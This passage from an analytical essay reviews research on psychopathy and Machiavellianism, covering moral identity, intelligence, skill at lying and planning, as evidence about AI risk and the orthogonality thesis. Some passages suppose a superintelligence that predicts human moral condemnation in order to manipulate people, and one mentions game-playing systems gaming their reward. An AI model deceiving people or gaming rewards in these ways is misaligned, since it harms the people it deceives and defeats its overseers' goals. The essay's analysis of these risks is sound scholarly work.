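The clearest difference is in how much people care about being moral. In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) measured moral identity, which is how central traits such as fairness and kindness are to a person's idea of who they are. Visitors to a research website filled in a questionnaire on psychopathic traits and rated their agreement with statements about moral identity, such as one saying that having these moral traits is an important part of who they are.

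Psychopathy was associated with a much weaker moral identity, with a standardised coefficient (which can be read much like a correlation) of −0.55 after adjusting for age, sex and education. On a second measure, people high in psychopathy valued practical traits such as being logical or funny about as much as other people did, so their weaker moral identity did not merely reflect less interest in describing themselves. The emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy, such as callousness and manipulativeness, best predicted a weak moral identity.

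Glenn and colleagues then gave dilemmas to 214 new volunteers and asked whether each sacrifice was morally appropriate. People with more psychopathic traits said yes more often and with more certainty (0.30), which conflicts with Tassy's finding that only choices differ. But taking these judgements into account only changed the relation between psychopathy and moral identity from −0.57 to −0.54, so they do not seem to explain why callous people care less about being good.

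The figure is probably too large, because asking people how callous they are and then how much being caring matters to them is partly asking the same question twice. Everyone in the study also chose to visit the website, and nobody observed how they behaved. Glenn and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathic traits lack a motive to act well, but they did not test this. Still, their results are better evidence than Cima's of a gap between judgement and motivation, because they measured something close to motivation rather than inferring it from a criminal record.

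### What a test of moral reflection would need

Almost all these tasks measure moral judgement, not moral reflection. Kohlberg's tests come closest to measuring reflection because they score people's reasons, but those reasons concern what Heinz should do for his wife, not anything the person being tested wants. Someone could get a perfect score without ever applying a moral principle to themselves.

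A proper test would have to start from one of the person's own aims. Suppose a man in prison for fraud plans to go back to selling investments when he gets out. An interviewer could ask him to talk through the plan and note whether he mentions the customers' interests unprompted. If he doesn't, the interviewer could raise them and see whether he takes them into account.

The interviewer could then offer him a good moral argument against the plan, a bad moral argument of the same length, and a practical objection, such as the difficulty of getting a licence. A man who is reflecting should respond more to the good moral argument than to the bad one. If both moral arguments sway him, he is probably trying to please the interviewer. If only the licence worries him, he is thinking about how to carry out the plan. Researchers would also have to check months later whether any change of plan had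 lasted once it began to cost him money and the interviewer was gone.

They would need to do the same with ordinary salesmen, because a poor result from the prisoner would mean little if most people did just as badly. The experiments on judgement cannot replace this comparison because they do not measure how much anyone reflects. They do show that many callous people can classify acts roughly as others do, which makes it less likely that ignorance stops them from reflecting.

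### The amoralist

Philosophers have used psychopaths to test motivational internalism, the theory that moral judgement brings motivation with it, so that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something is moved at least a little to do it. Many internalists allow exceptions for people who are depressed or otherwise not thinking rationally. Externalists believe that judgement and motivation are separate, and that decent people also happen to want to do what is right. An amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements but is unmoved by them, would be a counterexample to internalism if he made those judgements sincerely and was thinking rationally.

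The evidence does not show that psychopaths are real amoralists, people who judge an act wrong but feel no reluctance to do it. Crimes do not prove it, because a thief may feel some reluctance but want the money more. Some callous people may also have more lenient standards, and a man who sees little wrong with cheating is not an amoralist when he cheats, because he is acting in line with his own judgement. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses a study of online workers in the United States, which asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat from others both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's.

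Internalists also reply that when a psychopath calls stealing "wrong", he may only mean that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids. If so, he has not made a moral judgement, and his indifference proves nothing about people who have. The experiments cannot easily settle this, because someone who accurately reports other people's moral views would score the same as someone who sincerely holds them.

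In *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar treats moral judgement as a natural kind, whose nature we have to discover by investigation, and concludes that psychopaths' capacity for it is impaired but not absent. If he is right, psychopaths do not refute internalism. They are also weaker evidence for the argument from human cases, because their understanding and their concern may both be deficient, and a more intelligent agent with a fuller understanding might care more. But Blair's result was among the best evidence of impairment, and it did not appear in the forced-choice version. The remaining differences in judgement look too small to explain much of the difference in conduct.

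In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* (2022), David Sackris denies that people have a separate moral faculty that could be impaired. If we judge moral questions with the same abilities we use for everything else, nobody could lose moral judgement and keep the rest of their mind intact. We would then expect the null results and the finding that IQ helped Aharoni's offenders. This view would rule out the brilliant schemer with a broken moral sense. The cases could still show that a person can judge right and wrong competently and not care, but researchers would need direct evidence of the lack of concern because they could not infer it from a damaged faculty.

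Internalism also provides one of the main arguments against the orthogonality thesis. Häggström's last condition for the thesis to fail is that knowing the moral truth would compel an agent to act on it, and internalism is meant to show that it would. Ordinary internalism is too weak for that, because it guarantees only some motive to act, which a stronger motive can outweigh. Even people without psychopathic traits sometimes know they should repay a friend and don't, which casts doubt on compulsion. A defender of the argument would have to say that such people are irrational and that a superintelligence would not be.

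Dung replies that the argument misunderstands what internalism implies. Internalism limits what counts as a moral judgement, but it does not guarantee that an intelligent agent will make any. If a superintelligence was unmoved by what it knew about morality, an internalist would have to say that it had not judged anything to be wrong. It could still predict which acts people would condemn and use those predictions to get its way. Similarly, a confidence trickster needs to know what will outrage his victims but does not need to share their view. So the existence claim does not depend on whether internalism is true, although internalists and externalists will describe the trickster differently.

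## Intelligence and skill at manipulation in psychopathic and Machiavellian personalities

A confidence trickster who cares nothing for his victims shows strategic intelligence only if he is good at fooling them. Popular culture portrays psychopaths as skilled manipulators, such as Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*, and Cleckley listed good intelligence among the typical features of a psychopath. Psychologists have since compared psychopathic traits with IQ scores in tens of thousands of people. Much less research has tested whether callous and manipulative people are better than others at reading emotions, bargaining or getting away with a lie.

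### IQ scores

*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sanchez de Ribera et al., 2019) pooled 105 correlations between IQ and psychopathy and found an average of −0.07. Psychopathic people tend to score slightly lower, but psychopathy accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in IQ. The negative correlation came mainly from Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of psychopathy (r = −0.09). Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional half, had no relation to IQ (r = 0.01).

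The figure for Factor 1 may mask two opposite relations. Interpersonal traits such as glibness and conning were associated with slightly higher IQ (0.14), and emotional traits such as callousness with slightly lower IQ (−0.16). The 0.14 is only weak support for the popular picture of the clever charmer, because it only just reached statistical significance and nearly disappeared when the researchers looked at verbal and non-verbal ability separately.

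Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found no link between the interpersonal traits and intelligence. His meta-analysis of 143 studies covered the dark triad of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a trait marked by cynicism and calculated manipulation of others. Intelligence correlated with psychopathy at −0.08 (more than 34,000 people), with narcissism at 0.02 (about 2,600) and with Machiavellianism at 0.02 (about 1,900). As in the other meta-analysis, Factor 2 had a small negative correlation with intelligence.

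*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), an earlier meta-analysis of 48 samples, tested what it called the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to have exploitative personalities. It found no support for this, or for the opposite idea that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage. PsyPost reports a small study in which people high in Machiavellianism reasoned better, but the participants had above-average IQs and one of the researchers advised caution.

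One of Michels's results suggests a larger deficit. When he combined the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, psychopathy and IQ correlated at −0.32, although most of the studies had shown about −0.1 when he analysed them separately. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relation. But combining studies can also create a correlation. Suppose one study tested patients in a secure hospital who had high psychopathy scores and low IQs, and another tested better-educated people with low psychopathy scores. The combined data would show a negative correlation even if the two traits were unrelated within each group. With only seven studies, differences of this kind could account for much of the −0.32.

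IQ tests also leave out much of what a manipulator needs. The problems have fixed answers, and no opponent is trying to work out the test-taker's intentions.

### Reading other people

A manipulator needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. *Feeling, caring, knowing* compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, boys with autism and boys with neither. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on basic questions about what one character thinks, or thinks that another thinks. Nearly all the comparison boys did too, so the test was too easy to show whether anyone was unusually good.

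On a harder task about the intentions behind animated movements, the boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 12.3 and the comparison boys 13.8. This difference, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, was not statistically significant, but with roughly 20 boys in each group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The experiment gives some evidence that these boys understand other minds normally, but none that they do so better than other boys.

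Studies of adults have found similar results. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a British study of 110 young adults in which those with more psychopathic traits tended to share other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Another review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, cites several studies in which psychopathic people had no substantial difficulty working out what others felt. In two of these studies, their brain activity differed from the comparison group's, but their performance did not.

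The results for emotional intelligence give less support to the idea of the brilliant manipulator. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, use and manage one's own and other people's emotions. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies, some using questionnaires on which people rated themselves and others using tests with right and wrong answers. Scores on the tests correlated at −0.31 with Machiavellianism and −0.21 with psychopathy, after correction for measurement error. If the −0.31 is right and both traits follow a bell curve, about 29 of every 100 people in the most emotionally intelligent tenth would be above average in Machiavellianism, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

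The correlation between emotional intelligence and psychopathy depends heavily on the psychopathy scale. Across both kinds of emotional intelligence measure, it was −0.43 in studies using the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire that covers the whole dark triad, and −0.03 in those using the PCL-R. Some of the correlation may also be true by definition. Miao and colleagues point out that many researchers treat empathy as a core part of emotional intelligence, and lack of empathy is part of the usual description of psychopathy. A test may give someone credit for knowing how to comfort a colleague but not for knowing how to make him feel guilty.

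### Christie and Geis's bargaining games

Research on Machiavellianism began with the American psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis, who published *Studies in Machiavellianism* in 1970. They turned ideas from Machiavelli's writings into statements about human nature and how to treat people, for example that you should tell others what they want to hear. People who agree with the cynical statements and reject the trusting ones get a high score on their 20-item scale, the Mach IV. (The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, about the evolution of primate intelligence, does not concern this trait.)

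Christie and Geis then watched people bargain for money. In the best-known game, three players sat at a table with ten dollars on it. Any two of them could take the money as soon as they agreed how to divide it, and the third got nothing. A player about to be left out could offer one of the others a better deal. High scorers won more than half the money on average, and low scorers won very little. Christie and Geis thought high scorers did best when people dealt face to face, had room to improvise, and could be distracted by feelings unrelated to winning.

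This is some of the best evidence that manipulative people are good at getting their way, because it measures success directly. But the winners may have been no better at making deals, only more willing to break them, which gave them more options. Suppose a low scorer agrees to split the money evenly, then turns down a bigger share from the third player because he has given his word. He loses money, but he may bargain as well as anyone. The game also ended as soon as two players settled, so the winner never had to bargain again with the person he had dropped.

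Later researchers have doubted that the Mach IV identifies careful schemers. In his dissertation, *Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit* (2021), Michels notes that high scorers on the Mach IV tend to be impulsive, though Machiavellians are supposed to be patient planners. Miao and colleagues cite research in which questionnaires for Machiavellianism and psychopathy produced nearly identical personality profiles. A high score may therefore identify a mildly psychopathic person more often than a cold strategist. Someone skilled at managing his reputation might also hesitate to tell a psychologist that he flatters people to use them. So poor results for high scorers are weaker evidence against the existence of skilled schemers than they first appear.

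### Who gets away with lying

People high in the dark traits tend to lie more and to think they are good at it. In *What a tangled web we weave*, Jonason, Lyons and colleagues surveyed 447 people and linked both psychopathy and Machiavellianism to telling more lies. In *The Dark Triad and Deception Perceptions*, all three dark traits correlated with people's ratings of their own ability to deceive, and together they accounted for almost a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

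Experiments that count successful lies have produced different results. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, seated 75 adults in groups of five. Each person in turn spoke for about 20 seconds on a topic such as animal testing, giving either their real opinion or the opposite, as instructed on a tablet. The others judged whether the speaker was lying, and the best liars and the best judges won £50. The judges were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

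No dark trait predicted whose lies were believed, and none of the correlations was much larger than 0.1 in either direction. A study of 75 people would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four, so a large advantage is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one. People who thought lying more acceptable fooled others slightly more often (r = 0.25). Wright and colleagues suggest that such people have had more practice. The correlation may be a fluke, because the researchers tested 20 correlations between personality and performance, and about one of them would be significant by chance alone.

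Older experiments on Machiavellianism had inconsistent results. Wright and colleagues mention an early one in which high scorers lied more convincingly and five later ones that did not find this. A meta-analysis of this research found that high scorers had no overall advantage in lying.

Michels gave people longer to prepare. He and his colleagues asked 50 volunteers, mostly German students, to tell three personal stories on video, one of them invented. Thirteen raters tried to pick out the invented story and were wrong 61% of the time, compared with about 67% expected from guessing. Success at fooling them was not significantly related to psychopathy (r = 0.14), Machiavellianism (−0.02) or intelligence (0.15). The argument from human cases depends on something close to the combination of high intelligence with high psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The researchers found no sign that people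 with this combination lied especially well, but 50 people are far too few to rule this out, and nobody had offered them a reward for lying well.

Manipulative people also seem no better at spotting lies. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes a version of the group game played in a Romanian maximum-security prison. Among 80 prisoners, those with more psychopathic traits were worse at distinguishing lies from truth. That would handicap a strategist, who has to notice when an ally is about to betray him.

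Strategic intelligence also includes persuading people and forming alliances, but there is less evidence about these skills. Michels points out that researchers often assume, with little evidence, that people who like to manipulate others are good at it. His dissertation also included studies of social problem-solving and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Across the dissertation's measures of ability and success, he found that the dark traits were mostly weakly related to performance, and that people high in them tended to do slightly worse.

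### What a weak correlation implies

Because the correlations are so weak, there should still be many highly intelligent psychopathic people. Suppose that psychopathy and IQ both follow a bell curve and correlate at −0.10, slightly more strongly than either meta-analysis found. The most psychopathic 1% of adults would average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy and therefore about 0.27 below the mean in IQ, which is an IQ of about 96. About 1.1% of them would have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3% if there were no correlation.

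In a country of 100 million adults, the most psychopathic 1% would be a million people, and about 11,000 of them would have an IQ above 130. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, including the −0.32 from Michels's combined data.

| Correlation between psychopathy and IQ | Average IQ of the most psychopathic 1% | Share of them with an IQ above 130 | Number among 100 million adults |
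|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| −0.07 | 97 | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| −0.10 | 96 | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| −0.32 | 87 | 0.14% | 1,400 |

These figures depend on the bell curve holding at the extremes, where there is little evidence. Michels looked for a curved relation in his combined data and found no notable one, but the 966 people in the data had an average IQ of 93, so probably only about three of them had an IQ above 130.

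Still, one good case is enough to establish the existence claim. We would expect at least one such person among 100 million adults unless the correlation were stronger than about −0.65, roughly nine times the pooled estimate. The 11,000 do not establish the claim by themselves, because someone can have a high IQ without being skilled with people, or score high on psychopathy and still reflect morally. But the lying experiments suggest that callous people are about as good at deceiving others as everybody else. Since some people are very good at it, it would be surprising if none of the 11,000 were.

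The frequency claim has much less support. With a correlation of −0.10, about one in 200 adults with an IQ above 130 would be among the most psychopathic 1%, compared with one in 100 adults generally. Intelligence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is callous, but extreme callousness would still be rare among clever people. Failing to reflect on one's aims may be far more common than psychopathy, as it probably is among car dealers who sell bad loans because the other dealers on the street do. Neither IQ tests nor psychopathy scales measure this failure.

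## Whether missing moral concern damages planning

A high IQ and an ordinary ability to lie are of little use to someone who cannot keep to a plan. Hare describes a psychopath who wanted beer for a party but had left his wallet at home. Instead of walking back for it, he held up a petrol station with a lump of wood and badly hurt the attendant. Wonderly retells the story in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* because some philosophers think the man's foolishness is connected to his indifference to the attendant. If they are right, people who lack moral concern will usually be poor strategists.

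### Railton's argument

Railton (2020) gives the fullest version of this objection in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He starts with infants, who have to work out which adults are reliable, what they are trying to do, and how they treat one another in order to decide whom to learn from and whom to trust. Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to what matters morally may therefore have a common origin. If so, it would be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent mind without seriously damaging the rest of it. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he adds that machines would handle people better if they too formed these "quasi-moral" pictures of a situation.

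He offers psychopathy as suggestive evidence. He says psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others, and are not unusually rational. He thinks these deficits help explain why they have trouble maintaining long-term goals and relationships.

Railton sees that Machiavellians are harder to dismiss, since they can be quite intelligent and do well for years by taking advantage of other people's trust. He answers that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is much easier than building one. He compares self-driving cars that share what they learn on the road with cars that each keep their data to gain an edge. The cars that share data would learn to drive safely much sooner.

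The point about Machiavellians is plausible, but it only slightly weakens the argument from human cases. A confidence trickster can exploit trust that already exists among strangers without having to create it. People can also build useful institutions for selfish reasons. The owner of a drug company might not care about patients at all and still pay for honest trials, because a drug that fails will cost him money. The cars in Railton's own example also cooperate without caring about one another.

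### Learning from punishment

The claim about psychopaths is a more serious challenge, and psychologists have been testing it since the 1950s. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken built a maze with 20 choice points, each with four levers. One lever was correct, and one of the three wrong ones gave an electric shock. Psychopathic prisoners learned the route about as well as other people but were worse at learning to avoid the shocks, a skill psychologists call passive avoidance. Lykken thought psychopaths lacked this skill because they felt too little fear.

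Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the trouble lay in attention, and that a psychopath pursuing a reward fails to notice other information, including warnings. In 1986 he and David Kosson had prisoners learn by trial and error which two-digit numbers to respond to. When right responses earned money and wrong ones lost it, the psychopaths responded to more of the wrong numbers than other prisoners did. When there were only losses to avoid, they did as well as the others, which is hard to explain if psychopaths don't mind being punished.

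A card game produced a similar result the following year. Nine of the first ten cards won money, eight of the next ten, and so on until none did, and players could stop whenever they liked. Psychopaths played for too long and lost more than other prisoners. But when Newman and his colleagues displayed a running record of wins and losses and made everyone wait five seconds after each card, psychopaths stopped at about the same point as the others, so they could evidently use the information once they were made to look at it.

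Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997), in *Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance*, compared Newman's attention account with two others: that psychopaths are unusually drawn to reward, and that they are poor at inhibiting their behaviour. In their first experiment, heart rates and response speeds best fitted the attention and reward accounts. The results applied to psychopaths with low anxiety, and *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* notes that the avoidance deficit appears mainly in this group. This makes it harder to argue that the calm, fearless type of psychopath is the good strategist.

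The deficit is fairly small on average. In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) pooled the tests of Newman's account and found a correlation of 0.20, so about 56 of every 100 people above average in psychopathy would also be above average in this kind of inattention. They found the deficit for both the interpersonal and emotional traits and the impulsive and antisocial ones, which is a point in Railton's favour. Outside prison the deficit can be hard to find. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) gave a similar task to 98 Japanese students. Those with more psychopathic traits learned more slowly from one kind of feedback when losses were at stake, but performed as well as the other students overall.

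Gambling tasks have produced conflicting results. In the best-known one, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay well but lose money overall, and the other two pay less but leave the player ahead. Most people gradually move to the better decks. In 1999 Newman and two colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners did so about as readily as other prisoners, but in 2002 Blair's group found that psychopathic prisoners kept choosing the losing decks.

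Even a real deficit in attention might not be a deficit in reasoning. The philosophers Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti, whose reply Wonderly describes, argue that psychopaths sometimes miss information about how to get what they want but reason normally from the information they have. Missing information can still ruin a plan, as when a swindler fails to notice that his victim has phoned the police. But if they are right, the swindler might do much better with a cautious partner or a habit of pausing before he acts.

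### Which traits go with poor planning

If indifference to other people damages planning, the most callous people should be the worst planners. The best test is Burghart's *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies and 5,694 people. It examines executive functions, the mental skills people use to control their own thought and behaviour. Psychopathic people did slightly worse overall (by 0.23 of a standard deviation) and noticeably worse on planning (by 0.50). The planning figure is probably too high, because small studies with striking results seem to have been more likely to be published.

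Nearly all of the planning deficit was associated with impulsive and antisocial traits (0.44), and little of it with interpersonal and emotional ones (0.12). In studies that used the three-part model of psychopathy described earlier, or a similar questionnaire, disinhibition was associated with worse planning (0.46), and boldness had almost no relation to it. Meanness, the trait closest to a lack of moral concern, was associated with only slightly worse planning (0.11). With a difference that small, someone high in meanness would plan better than the average person about 46 times in 100.

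This counts against Railton's argument, but not conclusively. The figure for meanness comes from only five studies, and the true deficit could plausibly be as large as 0.42 or as small as zero. In the three studies that used the PCL-R or similar scales, the interpersonal and emotional traits were associated with a planning deficit of 0.39, not much less than the 0.52 for the traits in the other half of those scales.

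A much larger study of prisoners has since found no such deficit. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, gave 811 men a test of building towers from disks in as few moves as possible. No group of psychopathic traits predicted how well they did. The men averaged 10.1, compared with 10 for the general population. On verbal tests, the more glib and manipulative men did better than other prisoners, including on a test of holding back an automatic response, while those with a longer history of antisocial behaviour did worse on several tests. Callousness was not clearly linked to better or worse scores.

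Impulsive prisoners seem to lack patience. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* reports that among 214 men, those with an impulsive and irresponsible way of life spent less time thinking before their first move on a planning problem.

### Elliot and early brain damage

Tower puzzles take a few minutes, and nothing tempts the player to give up. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient, known as Elliot in his writing and EVR in the research papers, who did well on tests like these but could not run his life. Elliot was a successful businessman in his thirties when surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with damaged tissue from the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His IQ stayed well above average, but he could no longer organise a day's work and could spend a whole afternoon deciding how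 to sort some documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner against his family's advice, went bankrupt and divorced twice.

Damasio and his colleague Jeffrey Saver tested Elliot's knowledge of how to behave and found it intact. He could think of several ways to handle a social problem and predict their consequences, and he reasoned about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas at least as well as most adults. At the end of one session, after listing many options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio concluded that Elliot had lost the feelings that make one option seem better than another. Patients with similar injuries also keep choosing the bad decks in the gambling task, which Damasio's group designed to test them.

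Elliot's case supports part of Railton's argument, because it shows that good planning depends on emotion and that someone can lose the necessary emotions while keeping a high IQ. But Elliot was almost the opposite of the clever villain. He could reason about morality but could not look after his own interests, and nobody described him as cruel or manipulative. So his case cannot show that a lack of moral concern ruins planning. It also means that good scores on tower tests, like those of the 811 prisoners, are weak evidence that someone plans well in daily life.

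Injury in infancy does more damage. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two young adults with injuries to the same general region. A car ran over one of them, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. The other, a man of 23, had surgery for a brain tumour at three months. Both had roughly normal intelligence, educated parents, stable homes and siblings who behaved normally. Yet they stole and lied, ran up debts or lost jobs, made no plans and showed no guilt. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on the moral dilemmas, reasoning mostly about how to avoid punishment, as young children do.

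This is the best evidence for Railton's idea of a shared root. Elliot was injured as an adult and kept what he had learned about morality, while the other two seem never to have learned it. A child who cannot learn from harm to herself may also fail to learn from harm to others.

But there were only two patients, and a single injury could have caused both their lack of concern for others and their poor planning, without either causing the other. Someone who lacks concern for others for a different reason might still plan well. Anderson and colleagues noted that their patients differed from people with psychopathy. The patients' aggression was impulsive and served no goal, and their attempts to hide what they had done were childishly easy to see through.

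### "Successful" psychopathy

Some researchers have looked for callous people who do plan well. In 2001 Sharon Ishikawa and her colleagues recruited men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared psychopathic men who had criminal convictions with 13 who admitted to crimes but had never been convicted. The 13 did better than both the convicted psychopaths and ordinary men on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing without warning. Their hearts also reacted more strongly to stress. Thirteen men are too few to show much about how common such people are, and some may have avoided conviction by luck. But the result fits the idea that prison studies mostly find the psychopaths with poor self-control.

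Young (2020), in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*, describes an earlier survey with a similar result. Psychologists, lawyers and professors were asked whether they had known a successful person who fitted Hare's description of a psychopath. The people they described were more conscientious than the usual psychopath. This is weak evidence, since the respondents chose the cases and supplied the ratings.

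*What makes a "successful" psychopath?* (Lasko and Chester, 2021) used much better data, from a study that followed 1,354 American adolescents for seven years after a serious offence. Every six months, participants reported their psychopathic traits, their control over impulses and aggression, and any new crimes. Those who were more grandiose and manipulative at the start gained self-control faster. This relation was about twice as strong among those who did not reoffend, whom Lasko and Chester called successful.

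So manipulative traits do not prevent people from gaining self-control, but the study doesn't show that these young people became good strategists. A teenager who stays out of trouble but never holds down a job would count as successful in the study, whereas *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy* argues that success should also require high social status. Their faster improvement may only mean that they had more room to improve. Lasko and Chester, quoted in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates 'successful' from 'unsuccessful' psychopaths* (Ellwood, 2021), think they may still end up with less self-control than their more considerate peers. The prediction also used their scores at the start, so some may have become less callous as they gained self-control, and those people would not be examples of callous planners.

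The philosopher Jeanette Kennett would expect that. As Wonderly describes her view, a rational agent must be able to stand back from a desire, ask whether it gives a reason to act, and be guided by the answer. Kennett thinks psychopaths are very limited in this ability, and that anyone who had it would also be open to moral claims. But a person can stand back from a desire without asking a moral question. For example, a fraudster who wants to spend his takings on a sports car may decide against it because the car would attract attention, without thinking about the people he defrauded.

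### Dung's reply

Railton claims that systems will by default become morally sensitive as they become highly intelligent. As Dung recognises, this leaves an immoral superintelligence possible, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But Dung says the claim, if true, would still undermine the case for worrying about AI, because dangerous minds would be very unlikely.

Dung's main answer, described earlier, is that a superintelligence could understand morality very well and still not want to change its goals. This shows that an immoral superintelligence is possible, which Railton never denied, but it does less to show that one is likely. Railton defines moral sensitivity as the capacity to detect what matters morally and to respond appropriately, so on his view the learning that produces understanding tends to shape motives as well. He points out that toddlers help strangers without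 being promised a reward. Dung asks why a system that already has a fixed final goal would change it after learning about morality, whereas Railton's claim is about which goals a system will acquire while it is still learning.

Dung draws an argument about this from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for some outcomes and not others. They can choose almost any reward, and the system will become good at getting it. Some systems have learned to steer in endless circles in a video game because circling collected more points than playing properly. This is good evidence that skill need not bring sensible goals, at least in games. But Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of complicated tasks in the real world. If they couldn't, having those skills would limit which goals a system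 could have, which is close to what Railton suspects.

So Dung's reply doesn't settle what is likely. The research on psychopathy supports him more than he recognizes, because Railton's evidence that people do worse without moral concern comes largely from people who are also impulsive. Where researchers have measured meanness separately, they have found little or no associated loss in planning. These studies don't refute Railton's claim about development, since they tested adults, who may have learned to plan before they stopped caring about others, or with the help of people who did care. Studies of children who are callous from an early age but not impulsive would test the claim better. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes somewhat similar adolescents, who were persistently callous but had few conduct problems,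 little anxiety and little tendency to lash out. If they grow up to plan as well as other people, Railton's claim of a shared root will be much harder to defend.

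## Psychopathic traits among executives and political leaders

Callous people who plan well should be easier to find among those who run companies and countries than among prisoners. Researchers have asked whether psychopathic traits help people reach such positions and whether these traits help them do the job well afterwards. Reaching the position is the better test of strategic intelligence, because someone who gets promoted has achieved their own goal even if they then run their department badly.

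### Where "one in five CEOs" comes from

In September 2016 Nathan Brooks, an Australian forensic psychologist then working on his doctorate, spoke about psychopathy in business at a congress in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's press release, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reports that 21% of 261 supply chain management professionals had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits, a share comparable to that in prisons. It does not explain how Brooks and his colleagues measured the traits or where they set the cut-off.

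Supply chain professionals arrange the buying and moving of goods, and most of them do not run companies. But the press release also referred to the "upper echelons" of business, and headlines such as "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath, study finds" soon followed. Iowa State University later quoted that headline as an example of an overblown claim. A review paper by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, gave a similar figure for executives, but the journal retracted the paper in 2017. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon had mistakenly paraphrased another student's dissertation. The retraction is not evidence against the 21% figure, but that figure came from supply chain professionals, not CEOs.

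Another popular number comes from Simon Croom, a management professor and one of Brooks's collaborators. In *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (2021), he says that 12% of senior leaders display "a range of psychopathic traits", and infers that psychopathy is up to 12 times as common among them as in the general population. He gives no sample size or method. He also seems to compare executives who have some of the traits with the 1% of adults who would qualify as psychopaths, which would make psychopathy seem more common among executives than it is.

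A third figure, 3% or 4%, has better support. The British Psychological Society notes that the often repeated 3% for managers comes from a single study. It suggests that the clearest evidence of higher rates in business is a 2010 study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, who developed the PCL-R.

### The managers Babiak rated

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) describes 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management development programmes, which train promising staff for bigger jobs. Babiak was a consultant to the companies, which ranged from 150 to more than 40,000 employees. Just over three quarters of the 203 were men, and the average age was 46. They included 51 vice-presidents and 21 chief executives or presidents of companies or divisions.

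Babiak scored all of them on the PCL-R himself, using notes from his meetings with them, his observations of them at work, and conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He left out two items about criminal history that did not apply, and scaled the total for the other 18 to the usual maximum of 40 points.

Most of the managers had almost no psychopathic traits. The average score was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders, and 80% scored between 0 and 3. But eight managers (3.9%) reached the usual cut-off of 30. When the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, about 3% of the managers reached the equivalent cut-off, compared with 0.2% of a community sample. Because only eight people reached the usual cut-off, the true rate among managers like these could plausibly be between 2% and 8%.

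Babiak must have given the eight points for traits like impulsivity, irresponsibility and early behaviour problems, because nobody can reach 30 on the interpersonal and emotional traits alone. It is surprising that people with these traits were doing well in large companies, so either the companies tolerated a great deal or Babiak scored generously.

For many of the managers, the researchers also had anonymous ratings from five to ten people who worked with them, and the latest performance appraisal, usually by the immediate boss. Managers with higher PCL-R scores had a better reputation for communication (r = 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27), but a worse one for managing people (−0.49) and teamwork (−0.71). They also had worse appraisals (−0.41). Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy has more to do with style than with substance.

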